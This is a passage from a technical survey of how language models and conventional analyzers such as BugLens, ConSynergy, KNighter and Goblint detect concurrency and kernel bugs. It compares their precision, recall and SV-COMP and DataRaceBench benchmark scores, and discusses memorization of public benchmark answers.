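In the simplest combination, an analyzer searches for bugs and a model reviews each warning. Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *Towards More Accurate Static Analysis for Taint-Style Bug Detection in Linux Kernel*, built BugLens to do this for taint-style bugs, in which data from a user reaches a risky operation, such as an array access, without an adequate check. Suture, an existing analyzer, had produced 251 such warnings about Linux drivers, but only 24 were real bugs.

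Simply asking a model whether each warning is a real bug works badly, because models tend to take the presence of a check as proof of safety. The following function, modeled on one of their examples, shows the problem:

```c
int limit_index(int strict, int index) {
    if (strict != 0) {
        if (index >= TABLE_SIZE)
            index = TABLE_SIZE - 1;
    }
    return index;
}
```

It looks like a bounds check, but it does nothing when `strict` is zero. BugLens therefore takes the model through a fixed series of steps:

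1. Suppose an attacker could set the value to anything, and ignore all checks. If even that could do no harm, discard the warning.
2. Work out the conditions under which the program reaches the risky operation.
3. Trace the value back toward its source and collect every check on the way.
4. For each check, list the paths through it and the range of values that each path lets through.
5. Discard the warning only if no dangerous value can get past all of this.

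For `limit_index`, step 4 finds a path on which `index` can have any value, so the warning stays. The model can look up other functions and variables during the analysis. BugLens also asks the model several times and takes the most common answer. In Heelan's experiment, majority voting would have hidden the bug, but here it corrected several wrong dismissals because most runs had judged those warnings correctly.

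With OpenAI's o3-mini, BugLens kept all 24 real bugs and only 9 of the 227 false alarms, which raised precision from 0.10 to 0.72 at a cost of about ten cents per warning. Four of the 24 were vulnerabilities that people reviewing Suture's warnings had dismissed. One involved a check that a subtle path through the code bypasses, and two others required two user-controlled values to meet certain conditions at once. Nobody had recognized the four as bugs before, but Suture had already flagged them. Because BugLens only filters an analyzer's warnings, it can't find bugs that the analyzer misses.

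The reported 100% recall likewise covers only the real bugs among the warnings, and it depends on somebody knowing which warnings are real. If the reviewers and BugLens both dismissed a real bug, that bug would count as a correctly removed false alarm.

The results also vary greatly from model to model. The researchers tested several on 120 warnings, of which 22 were real:

| Model | Plain question: real bugs dismissed | Plain question: false alarms kept | BugLens: real bugs dismissed | BugLens: false alarms kept |
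| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini | 18 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 23 | 1 | 9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 | 51 | 13 | 2 |

The steps improved o3-mini's poor results, but they made Claude 3.7 Sonnet dismiss more than half of the real bugs. A team that switches to a new model would have to test the filter again on known bugs, even if the new model is better at most other tasks.

The researchers warn that their results may not carry over to data races, and there is good reason to expect races to be harder. The checks that determine whether a taint warning is real lie along the path from the user's input to the risky operation, whereas the code that determines whether a race is real can be in any other thread. To dismiss the warning about lines 17 and 34 of the example program, a model would have to show that nothing can free the session while `serve` is using it.

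### What a filter gains and loses

Some invented round numbers show the tradeoff. Suppose an analyzer produces 1,000 warnings, of which 100 are real, and a model keeps 90% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones. That leaves 90 real bugs and 45 false alarms, so precision rises from 10% to 67%, and ten real bugs are gone. In general, if a share *π* of the warnings is real and the filter keeps a share *r* of the real ones and *f* of the false ones:

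*precision after filtering* = *πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

| Invented case, 1,000 warnings | Real bugs kept | False alarms kept | Precision | Real bugs lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 real, one filter | 90 | 45 | 67% | 10 |
| 100 real, two such filters in a row | 81 | about 2 | 97% | 19 |
| 10 real, one filter | 9 | about 50 | 15% | 1 |

The second row assumes that the two filters make independent mistakes. Mistakes from two prompts to the same model are probably correlated, so the real result would fall between the first two rows. The third row shows the base-rate problem again. If few of the analyzer's warnings were correct before filtering, most of the warnings left by the same filter are still wrong.

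Whether losing ten bugs is acceptable depends on what the team would otherwise have done. At half an hour per warning, the full list takes 500 hours to read and the filtered one about 68. A team that would never have opened the full list can find up to 90 bugs it would have missed. But a team that ran a sound analyzer for assurance loses that assurance. The 1,000 warnings included every race in the code, and ten real ones are now among the 865 warnings that the model discarded. The team can find them only by going through those warnings again.

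The 90% counts only bugs the analyzer flagged, so the recall of the whole system can be lower. If the code contained 125 bugs and the analyzer flagged 100 of them, the combination would find 90 of 125, or 72%.

### Leaving dismissal to an analyzer

Li and colleagues, some of whom helped develop BugLens, measured these losses in June 2026 on 200 warnings about Android drivers, 40 of them real bugs. They ran BugLens with the newer GPT-5.5 and gave the same warnings to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which could search the whole kernel source. They also tested Codex with instructions to be especially careful not to dismiss real bugs. They compared these results with those of their own system, EVIDENT, in which a model never dismisses a warning.

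| System, with GPT-5.5 | Real bugs kept, of 40 | False alarms kept, of 160 | Precision of what remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BugLens | 26 | 33 | 44% |
| Codex | 22 | 36 | 38% |
| Codex, told to be careful | 29 | 37 | 44% |
| EVIDENT | 40 | 58 | 41% |

The four systems have similar precision on the warnings left after filtering. They differ only in how many real bugs they filter out, and a developer reading the filtered list couldn't see that number.

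The 14 bugs BugLens lost in the newer test don't directly contradict its perfect score from 2025, because the newer test left out the step that checks whether an error could do harm and counted a warning as real if the error could happen at all. But one of the 40 bugs is a confirmed vulnerability that both an earlier model-based filter and human reviewers had overlooked, so recall figures based on earlier labels can be too high.

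That bug shows how convincing a wrong dismissal can be. The driver rejects any value above 16, copies the value into the variable `n`, and then writes to a 16-element array in a loop bounded by `n`. The check appears to make the loop safe, but the value is a 64-bit number and `n` has only 32 bits. The negative number −(2³² − 17) passes the check and becomes 17 when the driver copies it, so the loop writes one element past the end of the array.

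In EVIDENT, the model writes a harness, a small C program that sets up the objects a driver function expects and calls it. Frama-C, the platform RacerF also uses, analyzes the harness together with the driver code. EVIDENT discards a warning only if this analysis shows that the reported error can't occur in that code. A harness is small enough for precise analysis, which would be impractical for the whole kernel.

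The weakness is that the analyzer's proof applies only to the harness, which may behave differently from the kernel. If the model assumed that users only send values from 0 to 16, Frama-C would correctly find no error in the harness but would miss the bug in the kernel. EVIDENT therefore makes every numeric input cover the full range of its C type. It also checks that the harness doesn't narrow the range afterwards, that the analysis reaches the suspicious line, and that it doesn't skip part of the path the original warning described. If a check fails, the model has to revise the harness.

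When the researchers removed the checks and let the model choose the input values, the system lost nine real bugs. When they kept the restrictions but let GPT-5.5 make the final decision after seeing Frama-C's results, the system lost four real bugs and removed slightly fewer false alarms than EVIDENT did.

EVIDENT lost no real bug with any of the four models tested, though the weaker ones left more warnings undecided. This is strong evidence for the design but not a guarantee. Losing none of 40 bugs is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 7%, and the checks don't prove that a harness preserves every bug. The team also hasn't tried EVIDENT on races, where a harness would have to start every thread that can touch the shared memory. If the model left out `close_session`, an analyzer would correctly prove that `serve` has no race in that harness.

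### Solvers that check a model's suspicions

*ConSynergy*, a system from December 2025, is aimed directly at concurrency bugs and gives the model a larger role. *Concurrency Bug Detection via Static Analysis and Large Language Models* (2025) describes its four stages:

1. A model identifies the shared variables, the locks and the places where threads start.
2. A slicer based on the Clang compiler cuts the program down to the statements that matter for concurrency. If the code doesn't compile, a model first repairs it with the help of the compiler's error messages.
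3. The model reasons step by step about how data could pass between threads and lists suspicious pairs of accesses.
4. For each pair, the model writes a short Python program that expresses the conditions for a bug as constraints. The SMT solver Z3 then decides whether they can all hold.

The slicer matters because it selects the code the model reads. From two SQLite source files of about 11,600 and 7,800 lines, it produced slices averaging 450 to 600 lines. The solver is useful for details that are hard to judge by eye. In one example, ten threads numbered 0 to 9 share an array without a lock. Thread *i* writes to position (*i* mod 6) + 6*i* and reads from position 2*i*. Threads 2 and 7 can race because thread 2 writes to position 14 and thread 7 reads from it.

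Across three sets of test programs, ConSynergy with GPT-4o achieved an average precision of 80.0% and a recall of 87.1%. GPT-4o alone had a recall of 98.3% but a precision of only 50.7%, about the precision a tool would get by flagging every program in a balanced benchmark. On 200 further programs from SV-COMP, the published scores imply that ConSynergy found 88 of the 100 buggy programs and wrongly flagged 15 of the 100 safe ones, compared with about 55 for models working alone. Even at ConSynergy's much lower rate, most alarms would be false in a codebase where bugs are rare.

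The last stage carries the name "formal verification", which can suggest more certainty than it provides. Z3's answer is reliable for the constraints it receives, but a model wrote those constraints. The session bug in the example program shows what can go wrong. Let *T₁₇* be the moment when line 17 runs, and so on for the other lines. A correct set of constraints is:

- *T₁₆* < *T₁₇* < *T₁₈* < *T₂₀*, the order within `serve`
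- *T₃₁* < *T₃₃* < *T₃₄*, the order within `close_session`
- *T₂₀* < *T₃₁* or *T₃₃* < *T₁₈*, because only one thread can hold `hits_lock` at a time
- *T₁₆* < *T₃₄* < *T₁₇*, the bug: the free comes between the check and the use

Z3 would find a solution, such as running the lines in the order 31, 33, 16, 34, 17, 18, 20. Now suppose the model writes only *T₂₀* < *T₃₁* on the third line, as if `serve` always got the lock first. Line 17 then always runs before line 34, the constraints have no solution, and the system dismisses a real bug. The model could just as easily omit the constraint that `ready` imposes on the buffer, and Z3 would then find a "race" that can't happen.

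ConSynergy returns error messages to the model when a script fails to run. About 12% of first attempts contained such errors, and returning the messages repaired more than 90% of them. But a script with a wrong constraint usually runs without an error message. Similarly, a proof checker can verify a model's proof even if the proven statement doesn't match the program.

Even so, the solver improves the results. When the researchers let the model judge the suspicious paths itself, F1 on one set of programs fell from 0.813 to 0.704. In a separate experiment, they kept the solver but had the model do the slicing that Clang normally does, and F1 fell to 0.684. Both experiments support the general case for combining models with analyzers, because the same model did worse without the conventional tool.

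Each stage can also lose bugs that later stages cannot recover. On DataRaceBench, GPT-4o's F1 was 0.936 after the data-flow stage and 0.824 at the end. (Elsewhere the paper gives 0.971 and 0.786 for what appears to be the same decline.) In one SV-COMP program, two threads coordinate through ordinary flags, much like `ready`. The slicer dropped the line that sets one of the flags, so the other thread's code seemed never to run.

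Sending the solver's feedback back to the model and adding a second model as a critic recovered 9 of 12 bugs that the system had missed. The test used only the 12 programs containing those bugs, so it couldn't show whether the changes also cause more false alarms on safe code.

### Models that write the checker

A model can also write the analyzer's rules before the analysis starts. *KNighter* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) starts from patches that fixed bugs in the Linux kernel. One such patch added a missing check after a call to `devm_kzalloc`, which allocates memory and returns NULL if it fails. The kernel calls this function in more than 7,000 places, so the same mistake was likely to exist elsewhere, but having a model read every call would be expensive.

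KNighter has a language model describe the mistake that a patch fixed, plan a way to detect it and write a checker for the Clang Static Analyzer. The checker must flag the code from before the patch and no longer give that warning once the patch is applied. KNighter then runs the checker on the whole Linux kernel. A second model examines a sample of five warnings, and if too many look false, KNighter revises the checker and tests it on the original patch again.

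KNighter turned 61 patches into 39 checkers that passed the test on the original bug, and 37 remained after the revisions. These checkers, along with others from 100 more patches for missing NULL checks, found 92 new kernel bugs that were 4.3 years old on average. Developers had confirmed 77 and fixed 57 by the time of publication. Writing a checker cost about 24 cents per patch. The researchers checked 90 reports by hand, and 29 (32%) were false alarms.

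That share applies to reports that had already passed a model-based filter, so KNighter can lose real bugs the same way BugLens can. In a separate test on 79 reports, the filter kept all seven real bugs and removed 50 of the 72 false alarms, but seven bugs are too few to show that it rarely discards real ones.

This approach has practical advantages over asking a model about the code directly. A finished checker gives the same answer every time, runs without model fees, and contains rules that a developer can read and correct. Smatch, an analyzer that kernel developers have long used, found none of KNighter's confirmed bugs. Developers have had years to fix what Smatch reports, which makes this result less surprising, but it still means that the old patches contained knowledge nobody had built into Smatch.

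The evidence for concurrency bugs is thin, since only 5 of the 61 patches fixed one. KNighter produced valid checkers for three of those five, and for three of the seven patches that fixed use-after-free bugs. Yang and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to multithreaded code, where it is hard to determine through static analysis whether a program uses its locks properly. A checker of this kind could plausibly enforce a rule such as "never free this field without holding that lock". Writing one that recognizes the ksmbd logoff bug would be much harder, because the code waits for some other requests but not all of them.

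### Confirming a suspicion by running it

A test run can settle a suspicion without anyone having to trust a model's reasoning or its constraints. The difficulty lies in producing the right interleaving. If an analyzer or a model suspects lines 17 and 34 of the example program, a tool that controls the threads can force the issue:

1. Let `close_session` run until just before line 34 and hold it there.
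2. Let `serve` run past the check on line 16 and hold it before line 17.
3. Release `close_session`, which frees the session.
4. Release `serve`, which writes to the freed memory, and let ThreadSanitizer report it.

Forcing a program to run a particular thread interleaving turns a bug that might appear once in a million ordinary runs into one that appears every time. The agent in *REINS* works similarly, with a model choosing which interleaving to try.

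The same method can't produce a report about the buffer, because `close_session` skips line 37 until `serve` has set `ready`. Reporting nothing is correct here, but a tool would also miss a real bug if the test never sent the logout request that starts `close_session`, or if the bug needed a device that the test machine lacks.

*Black-Box Bug-Amplification for Multithreaded Software* (Weiss, Amram and colleagues, 2025) lists further reasons why real bugs fail to show up. Trying every possible schedule takes too long for large programs, random schedules can miss deeply hidden bugs, and even light monitoring can change the timing enough to hide a failure. The paper's method varies the inputs rather than the schedule, using a statistical model to predict which settings fail most often. On 17 small simulated programs, it often made failures about ten times as frequent as random sampling did.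 Simulations are weak evidence about large systems, but the result suggests that a tool that forces the right interleaving with the wrong input may still miss the bug.

A failed attempt to reproduce a bug should count more against a report if attempts usually succeed on real bugs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all reports are real and a tool can reproduce half of the real ones. Out of 100 reports, it confirms 25 and fails on 75, and 25 of those 75 are real. A failed attempt lowers the chance that a report is real from 50% to 33%, which is hardly enough to justify discarding it. K-Repro reproduced a little over half of the known kernel bugs it was tested on, which suggests that assuming a 50% success rate isn't too pessimistic, at least for systems from earlier in 2026.

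A run that triggers the reported failure is much stronger evidence, but it can mislead if a model also wrote the test program. A test that starts two `close_session` threads would free the session twice and crash, even though the program's `main` never starts more than one. That crash proves that the functions can fail when called that way. To prove a bug in the program, the run has to start where the program itself starts, as it did when OpenAI's triage agents triggered flaws on a running kernel.

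Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure. ThreadSanitizer detects data races, but not atomicity violations in code that holds a lock for every access. XRust, the October 2026 tool for Linux drivers written in Rust, can identify failures without a description of the correct behavior. It runs two operations one after the other, in both orders, and then runs them at the same time. If the final result matches neither of the earlier results, the operations interfered with each other. For example, two increments of a counter that starts at 0 give 2 in either order, so a result of 1 reveals a bug.

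Xu and colleagues generated 1,654 such tests for ten drivers, using an analysis of the shared data to choose the pairs of operations. The tests exposed two bugs, and the kernel's maintainers confirmed one and accepted a fix.

Patches are also hard to check, because the evidence that one works is that the bug no longer appears. *DR.FIX* (Behrang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Uber that gives a model a race report from ThreadSanitizer and a similar past fix, then runs the relevant tests 1,000 times on the patched code. Over 18 months, it produced patches for 224 of 404 races in Uber's Go code, and developers accepted 193. They rejected some of the others as incorrect even though the tests had passed. If a bad patch left a race that appeared in one run in 1,000 on average, all 1,000 runs would still pass 37% of the time. *An End-to-End Approach for Fixing Concurrency Bugs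 via SHB-Based Context Extractor* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) presents ConFixAgent, which uses the Java tool JPF to run different interleavings, both to expose a bug and to check the patch. It fixed 29 of 33 non-deadlock bugs but only 4 of 10 deadlocks, and the researchers had excluded bugs that JPF couldn't find.

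## Who detects more on programs with known answers

Most of the results so far come from teams that chose their own test programs. A direct comparison needs programs whose bugs are already known. For data races, most of these come from two public collections, DataRaceBench and the race category of SV-COMP. Their scoring differs so much that a tool can lead on one measure and come last on another.

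### Two collections of labeled programs

DataRaceBench, in the version that Chen and colleagues describe, contains 201 small C and C++ programs. They use OpenMP, an extension in which a line above a loop tells the compiler to divide the loop's iterations among several threads. The first program contains this loop:

```c
#pragma omp parallel for
for (i = 0; i < len - 1; i++)
    a[i] = a[i+1] + 1;
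```

Each loop iteration reads the array element that the next iteration writes. If two threads run those iterations, nothing orders the read and the write, so the program's label is "yes". A comment in the file also gives the line and column of both accesses.

Some labels depend on a single word. In program 193, one thread writes `x` and then sets a flag inside a critical section, a block that works like a lock. Another thread waits for the flag inside another critical section before it also writes `x`. The program has a race because the sections have different names, A and B, which makes them different locks. It would be safe if both were named A.

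SV-COMP's race category is larger, with 773 race-free programs and 213 with a race in 2026. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, explain how the competition checks its labels. Anyone can contribute a program and its expected verdict to a public repository. The organizers run all the tools on it, and the teams can challenge a verdict that looks wrong. The organizers usually don't score programs that have to be changed after a deadline, and they excluded 44 race programs in 2026. Because the developers of dozens of tools look for mistakes, these labels are probably more reliable than those of most benchmarks.

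That reliability makes the benchmark less realistic. Holter and colleagues point out that SV-COMP accepts only programs with a known answer and at most one violation, and real programs meet neither condition. By 2023 the competing tools had together proved the absence of races in 678 of the 705 race-free programs then in the category. They proved this for only two of 18 real programs.

### GPT-4 and Intel Inspector in 2023

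Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023) published an early comparison on DataRaceBench in *Data Race Detection Using Large Language Models*. They removed the comments from 198 of the programs and asked four models whether each program had a race. They compared the models with Intel Inspector, a dynamic detector. The table gives each model's result with its best prompt, and the first row gives the score for answering "yes" every time.

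| Tool | Racy programs flagged, of about 100 | Safe programs flagged, of about 98 | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always "yes" | 100 | 98 | 0.671 |
| Intel Inspector | 88 | 44 | 0.762 |
| GPT-4 | 78 | 28 | 0.757 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69 | 54 | 0.619 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 66 | 55 | 0.597 |
| StarChat-beta | 63 | 61 | 0.563 |

GPT-4 and Inspector are effectively tied, because an F1 gap of 0.005 on fewer than 200 programs is too small to separate them. Inspector found more races, and GPT-4 raised fewer false alarms. The other three models did worse than a tool that ignores the code. Further training on labeled examples raised StarChat-beta's F1 only to about 0.60 and hardly changed Llama 2's.

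The models did far worse when they also had to identify the racing variables. GPT-4 gave a correct answer for only 14 of the 100 racy programs, and its F1 fell to 0.193. Some of that drop may come from the longer prompt. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 for the same details, even its correct "yes" answers fell from 66 to 35. Still, many of GPT-4's correct "yes" answers were probably guesses or right for the wrong reason.

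Chen and colleagues conclude that models can't compete with traditional tools when developers need these details. They didn't score Inspector on that task, but the conclusion is plausible, since a dynamic detector like Inspector normally reports the two accesses it observed. The experiment didn't include a static analyzer, so it provides no evidence about them.

### Naming the variable and the line

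*DRPBench*, a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, uses the harder task as its standard test. It contains 1,003 programs from SV-COMP, with 549 data races marked by hand, each with its variable and lines. *DRPBench* tested 15 models, including some that reason at length before answering and some that work as agents.

Gemini 3 with extended reasoning came first with an F1 of 74.89%. Most of the models scored below 60%, and Llama 3 70B scored 8.80%. GPT-4 got a similar score of 75.7% in 2023, but on the easier task of answering yes or no, and it scored 19.3% when it had to name variables. The two benchmarks use different programs, so the size of the improvement since then is uncertain, but it's too large to be due to the choice of programs alone. Stronger models have come out since Gemini 3, so the best current models can probably score at least as high.

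The researchers identify two main ways in which models fail. They call one "shared-variable distraction": a model becomes less accurate when a shared variable appears many times. This made-up program shows how that could happen:

```c
 1  pthread_mutex_t m = PTHREAD_MUTEX_INITIALIZER;
 2  int total;
 3
 4  void *add(void *arg) {
 5      pthread_mutex_lock(&m);
 6      total = total + 1;
 7      if (total > 100)
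 8          total = 0;
 9      pthread_mutex_unlock(&m);
10      return NULL;
11  }
12
13  void *show(void *arg) {
14      pthread_mutex_lock(&m);
15      int copy = total;
16      pthread_mutex_unlock(&m);
17      printf("%d %d\n", copy, total);
18      return NULL;
19  }
```

If one thread runs `add` while another runs `show`, the read of `total` on line 17 races with the writes on lines 6 and 8. The two functions hold the lock `m` during every other access to `total`. A model might generalize from that pattern and report the program as safe, or it might detect a problem but attribute it to line 15. A lockset analyzer avoids these mistakes because it computes the lockset separately for each access, however many there are.

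The other failure is "synchronization-logic myopia", in which a model can't interpret synchronization that the programmer built in an unusual way. In the following function, again made up, an atomic variable serves as a lock:

```c
atomic_int busy;
int total;

void *add(void *arg) {
    while (atomic_exchange(&busy, 1))
        ;                          /* wait */
    total++;
    atomic_store(&busy, 0);
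    return NULL;
}
```

The exchange writes 1 to `busy` and returns the old value in one indivisible step. Only a thread that gets back a 0 leaves the loop, so two threads can't update `total` at the same time. Now suppose the programmer had split the exchange into two steps:

```c
    while (atomic_load(&busy))
        ;                          /* wait */
    atomic_store(&busy, 1);
```

Two threads can both read 0 before either writes 1, and then they race on `total`. The two versions look similar, and a model has to work through the interleavings to tell them apart.

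This failure weakens part of the case for language models, which are supposed to handle unusual synchronization better than fixed rules do. Small test programs often lack the comments and names that would help the models. An analyzer that recognizes only standard locks would also make a mistake here, because it would report both versions of `add` when only the second has a bug.

### An agent against three conventional tools

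At the Internetware conference in July 2026, a team mostly from Xidian University in China presented a much larger comparison, covering more than 3,950 files with over 1.4 million lines of code from standard benchmarks, Linux kernel verification tasks and large real projects. The team tested models with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters with a direct question, with step-by-step reasoning, and as an agent that works in several stages. They compared the best setup with ThreadSanitizer and two static tools, OpenRace and SVF.

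The agent had the best F1, mainly because it raised fewer false alarms. Its precision was significantly higher than that of the other tools, and its recall was comparable. It also didn't need to compile or run the code. The ranking doesn't show how large the lead was, but this is the best direct evidence that a model-based system can beat conventional race detectors on the same files.

The choice of tools limits what the comparison can show. It left out the tools that do best in SV-COMP, such as Goblint, Deagle and RacerF, and ThreadSanitizer is at a disadvantage on files without good tests. On the real projects, recall can only be the share of *known* races found, so which approach looks best depends partly on the people or tools that compiled the list.

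The team also found that the models and the conventional tools produce false alarms on different code patterns, which supports combining the two.

### What static analyzers score in SV-COMP

In SV-COMP, a tool can answer that a program is race-free, that it has a race, or that the result is unknown. A correct "race-free" earns 2 points and a correct "race" earns 1. A false alarm loses 16 points, and calling a racy program race-free loses 32. "Unknown" scores 0.

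Let *q* be the probability that a tool's answer is right. Answering gains points on average only if:

*2q* − 32(1 − *q*) > 0 for "race-free", and *q* − 16(1 − *q*) > 0 for "race".

Both conditions work out to *q* > 94%, so a tool should answer "unknown" when its confidence is lower than that. If Chen and colleagues had used these points in 2023, GPT-4 would have scored about −940 and Intel Inspector about −860, while a tool that always answered "unknown" would have scored 0.

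Schwarz and Erhard list the 2025 verdicts of the tools that proved the most programs race-free. The 2025 scores below are calculated from those verdicts using the points above. The 2026 scores come from the SV-COMP (2026) results page.

| Tool | Proved race-free, 2025, of 794 | Races credited, 2025, of 235 | Wrong verdicts, 2025 | Score 2025, of 1,823 | Score 2026, of 1,759 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
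| CoOpeRace | 754 | 6 | 1 racy program declared safe | 1,482 | 1,439 |
| Goblint | 712 | 0 | none | 1,424 | 1,426 |
| RacerF | 674 | 68 | 4 false alarms | 1,352 | 1,398 |
| Deagle | 685 | 0 | 1 racy program declared safe | 1,338 | 1,352 |
| Infer | 747 | 0 | 213 racy programs declared safe | −5,322 | did not run |

CoOpeRace calls other tools, including Goblint. *Improvements in Software Verification and Witness Validation* (Beyer and Strejček, 2025) classifies it as a meta verifier, and the organizers leave meta verifiers out of the official ranking. Infer's row shows why the penalties matter, because Infer proved more programs race-free than Goblint only by declaring nearly every program safe.

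The column of credited races understates what some tools found. A tool gets credit for a race only if another program confirms its witness, a description of an execution that leads to the race. On the same 1,029 programs, Dacík and Vojnar counted 203 correct race reports from Deagle and 98 from RacerF. These counts are higher than the credited ones, probably because no other program confirmed the remaining reports. A developer would still have found the uncredited reports useful.

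The scoring also rewards proofs much more than bug finding. In 2026 a tool could earn 1,546 points by proving every safe program race-free, but only 213 by finding every race. Goblint can therefore rank first without reporting a race. SV-sanitizers, which runs the programs under dynamic detectors, can report races but can't prove a program race-free. Its score of 83 is what a tool would get for 83 confirmed races and no mistakes.

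### Why the two kinds of score don't compare

It's tempting to set Gemini 3's F1 of 0.75 beside an F1 for the analyzers, calculated from their verdicts. But somebody would first have to decide what "unknown" means. A developer looking for bugs might ignore undecided programs, in which case "unknown" counts as "no race". A developer who needs assurance has to examine them, so for that purpose "unknown" counts as a warning. The 2025 results give very different scores under the two readings:

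| Tool | F1 if "unknown" means no race | F1 if "unknown" means a possible race |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goblint | 0 | 0.85 |
| RacerF | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Deagle | 0.93 | 0.81 |

Goblint ranks either first or last, depending on how its inconclusive answers are counted. This problem rarely arises with language models because the usual prompts require a yes or a no.

These figures are also based on one verdict per program, while *DRPBench* grades each race. If *DRPBench*'s 1,003 programs include about as many racy ones as SV-COMP's race category, each racy program has more than two marked races on average. A tool that stopped after the first race in each program, which is all that SV-COMP requires, would then find at most about 43% of the marked races. Its F1 could not exceed 0.60, even if every race it reported was real.

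So Deagle's 0.93 in SV-COMP and Gemini 3's 0.75 on *DRPBench* don't show which would do better on the same programs. The closest thing to a shared measure is ConSynergy's yes-or-no test on 200 SV-COMP programs, where GPT-4o-generation models working alone wrongly flagged about 55 of the 100 safe ones. Deagle flagged none of the 794 safe programs in the full category. On small C programs of this kind, the best conventional tools were clearly ahead of the models in that test. Nobody has published an equally direct comparison between the same tools and a current model.

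### Whether the answers have leaked

A model may also score well because its training data included the answers. Language models are trained on huge amounts of public text and code, and both collections are public. SV-COMP's repository lists the expected verdict for every program. DataRaceBench's file names end in "yes" or "no", and the comments give the racing lines. Removing the comments before a test doesn't help if the original file was in the training data. Chen and colleagues also published the programs as pairs of questions and answers for training models.

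The 2023 study only partly checked whether its models had been trained on DataRaceBench. The researchers reviewed the training sources of Llama 2 and StarChat-beta and, as far as they could tell, neither included it. They gave no such assurance for GPT-4, the only model that did well.

*DRPBench* is less exposed to memorization because people added the variable and line labels later. A model that had memorized "this program has a race" would still need to locate the race. Older copies of the programs might still help, since many come with comments or discussions that explain the bug. The low scores of most models suggest that few rely on memorized answers alone, but memorization could still have raised the best scores by several points.

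Conventional tools can exploit known answers too. In 2024, SV-COMP's organizers disqualified Deagle from several categories because, according to Schwarz and Erhard, it recognized individual test programs instead of analyzing them. Deagle later returned to the competition and in 2026 won the overall concurrency category, which combines races with three other properties.

A milder form of this breaks no rules. Before each competition, developers see how their tools do on the public programs and fix the errors, so the tools gradually come to fit those programs and can do unexpectedly badly on new ones. This may partly explain why RacerF raised five times as many false alarms on the 90 programs by Bund and colleagues as on SV-COMP's 1,029, though the unusual synchronization in those 90 probably explains most of the difference.

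Researchers could check both kinds of tool for memorization by making small edits that reverse the correct answer, such as renaming critical section B to A in program 193. A tool that analyzes the code should change its verdict, while one that has memorized the program would probably repeat the old one. Researchers could also rename variables and rearrange functions, which should leave the verdict unchanged.

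### Deadlocks, atomicity violations and memory errors

All of these comparisons concern data races, although atomicity violations and deadlocks together made up three quarters of the kernel bugs that Gong and colleagues classified. SV-COMP tests C programs for six properties, which don't include freedom from deadlock.

Atomicity violations can appear in SV-COMP indirectly, in a category that tests whether any interleaving can make a program reach a forbidden point, such as a failed assertion. A violation may be detected this way if the programmer has asserted a condition that it breaks. In 2026 this category had 371 correct and 350 faulty concurrent programs, so finding bugs counts for much more than in the race category. Deagle ranked first with 847 of 1,092 points, while Goblint, which is strong at proving programs race-free, scored only 106.

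The 2026 category for memory errors, such as use-after-free, in concurrent programs contains 716 safe programs and only 33 faulty ones. A tool that found none of the errors could still earn 1,432 of the 1,465 points. Deagle's leading score of 1,244 is therefore evidence that it can prove small programs safe, but gives almost no indication of how many memory errors it finds.

There is even less evidence for language models. *DRPBench* and the Internetware comparison cover only data races. Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) consider deadlocks, but their benchmark measures how well models *write* concurrent code, and a model that is good at avoiding a mistake in its own code might still miss it in someone else's. For use-after-free bugs, the main evidence is still the individual cases found in the Linux kernel.

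### A test that would settle the dispute

A convincing test would have to give models and analyzers the same unfamiliar code and grade them in the same way. It could work as follows:

1. Collect concurrency bugs that developers fixed after the models' training data ends, and keep the code from both before and after each fix.
2. Include deadlocks, atomicity violations and use-after-free bugs as well as data races, in roughly the proportions found in real projects.
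3. For each bug, record an input and an interleaving that trigger it, and check that the same interleaving no longer causes a failure after the fix.
4. Give every tool the whole project and the same budget, and require it to name the type of bug and the lines involved, or to answer "unknown".
5. Run each model several times, and publish the undecided cases separately.

The pairs in step 1 are the most important part. A tool would get credit only if it reported the bug in the old version but not in the fixed one. A tool that always answered "yes" would score zero, and one that tossed a coin would score 25%. Because the two versions differ by only a few lines, a tool couldn't succeed by judging whether the code looks suspicious in general. To measure false alarms at a realistic base rate, the test would also need a lot of ordinary code with no known bugs, and people to check what the tools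 report there.

*ConcurBugBench* (2026), a project of Columbia University's DAPLab, would provide some of this. It contains about 200 real bugs from production code in Go, Rust, C and C++, and tests whether agents can find, trigger and repair them. DAPLab says each bug has its own deterministic check, so the result wouldn't depend on anyone's opinion of a report. The benchmark was still under development in July 2026.

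The first stage, locating the bug, could include static analyzers, but Goblint and RacerF analyze only C. If the bugs are split equally among the four languages, that leaves about 50 for the comparison. A measured recall of 50% would then have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so only a large difference between an agent and an analyzer would be detectable.

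## How many reports on real code are false alarms

A benchmark can't show how many of a tool's reports will be wrong on ordinary code, where bugs are rare and nobody has a complete list of them. To find out, somebody has to read and judge each report. The Linux kernel is the best place to compare such audits. Researchers have checked static race detectors on it since at least 2003, and since early 2026 a system of language models has reviewed the patches, or proposed changes, that developers send to its main mailing lists.

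### RacerX and the difficulty of judging a race

Engler and Ashcraft (2003), in *RacerX*, ran a lockset analyzer on version 2.5.62 of the kernel. They note that even a simple analysis finds thousands of unprotected accesses to shared memory in a large system, and that the hard part is picking out the ones that can cause problems. RacerX therefore ranks its reports, partly by guessing which accesses programmers meant to protect. If *s* of *n* accesses happen under a lock, it calculates:

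*z* = (*s*/*n* − 0.8) / √(0.8 × 0.2 / *n*)

The 0.8 is the share of accesses that Engler and Ashcraft expected to happen under a lock by coincidence. In one driver, 37 calls to a function ran with hardware interrupts switched off, which protects data much as a lock does, and one call ran with them on. That gives a *z* of about 2.7, so the protection was probably deliberate and the one exception, which RacerX reported as an error, was probably a mistake.

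Engler and Ashcraft also checked a commercial operating system, whose paid developers could help them judge the reports.

| Reports inspected | Confirmed bugs | Unconfirmed | Harmless races | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Races, Linux | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Races, commercial system | 7 | 4 | 13 | 14 |
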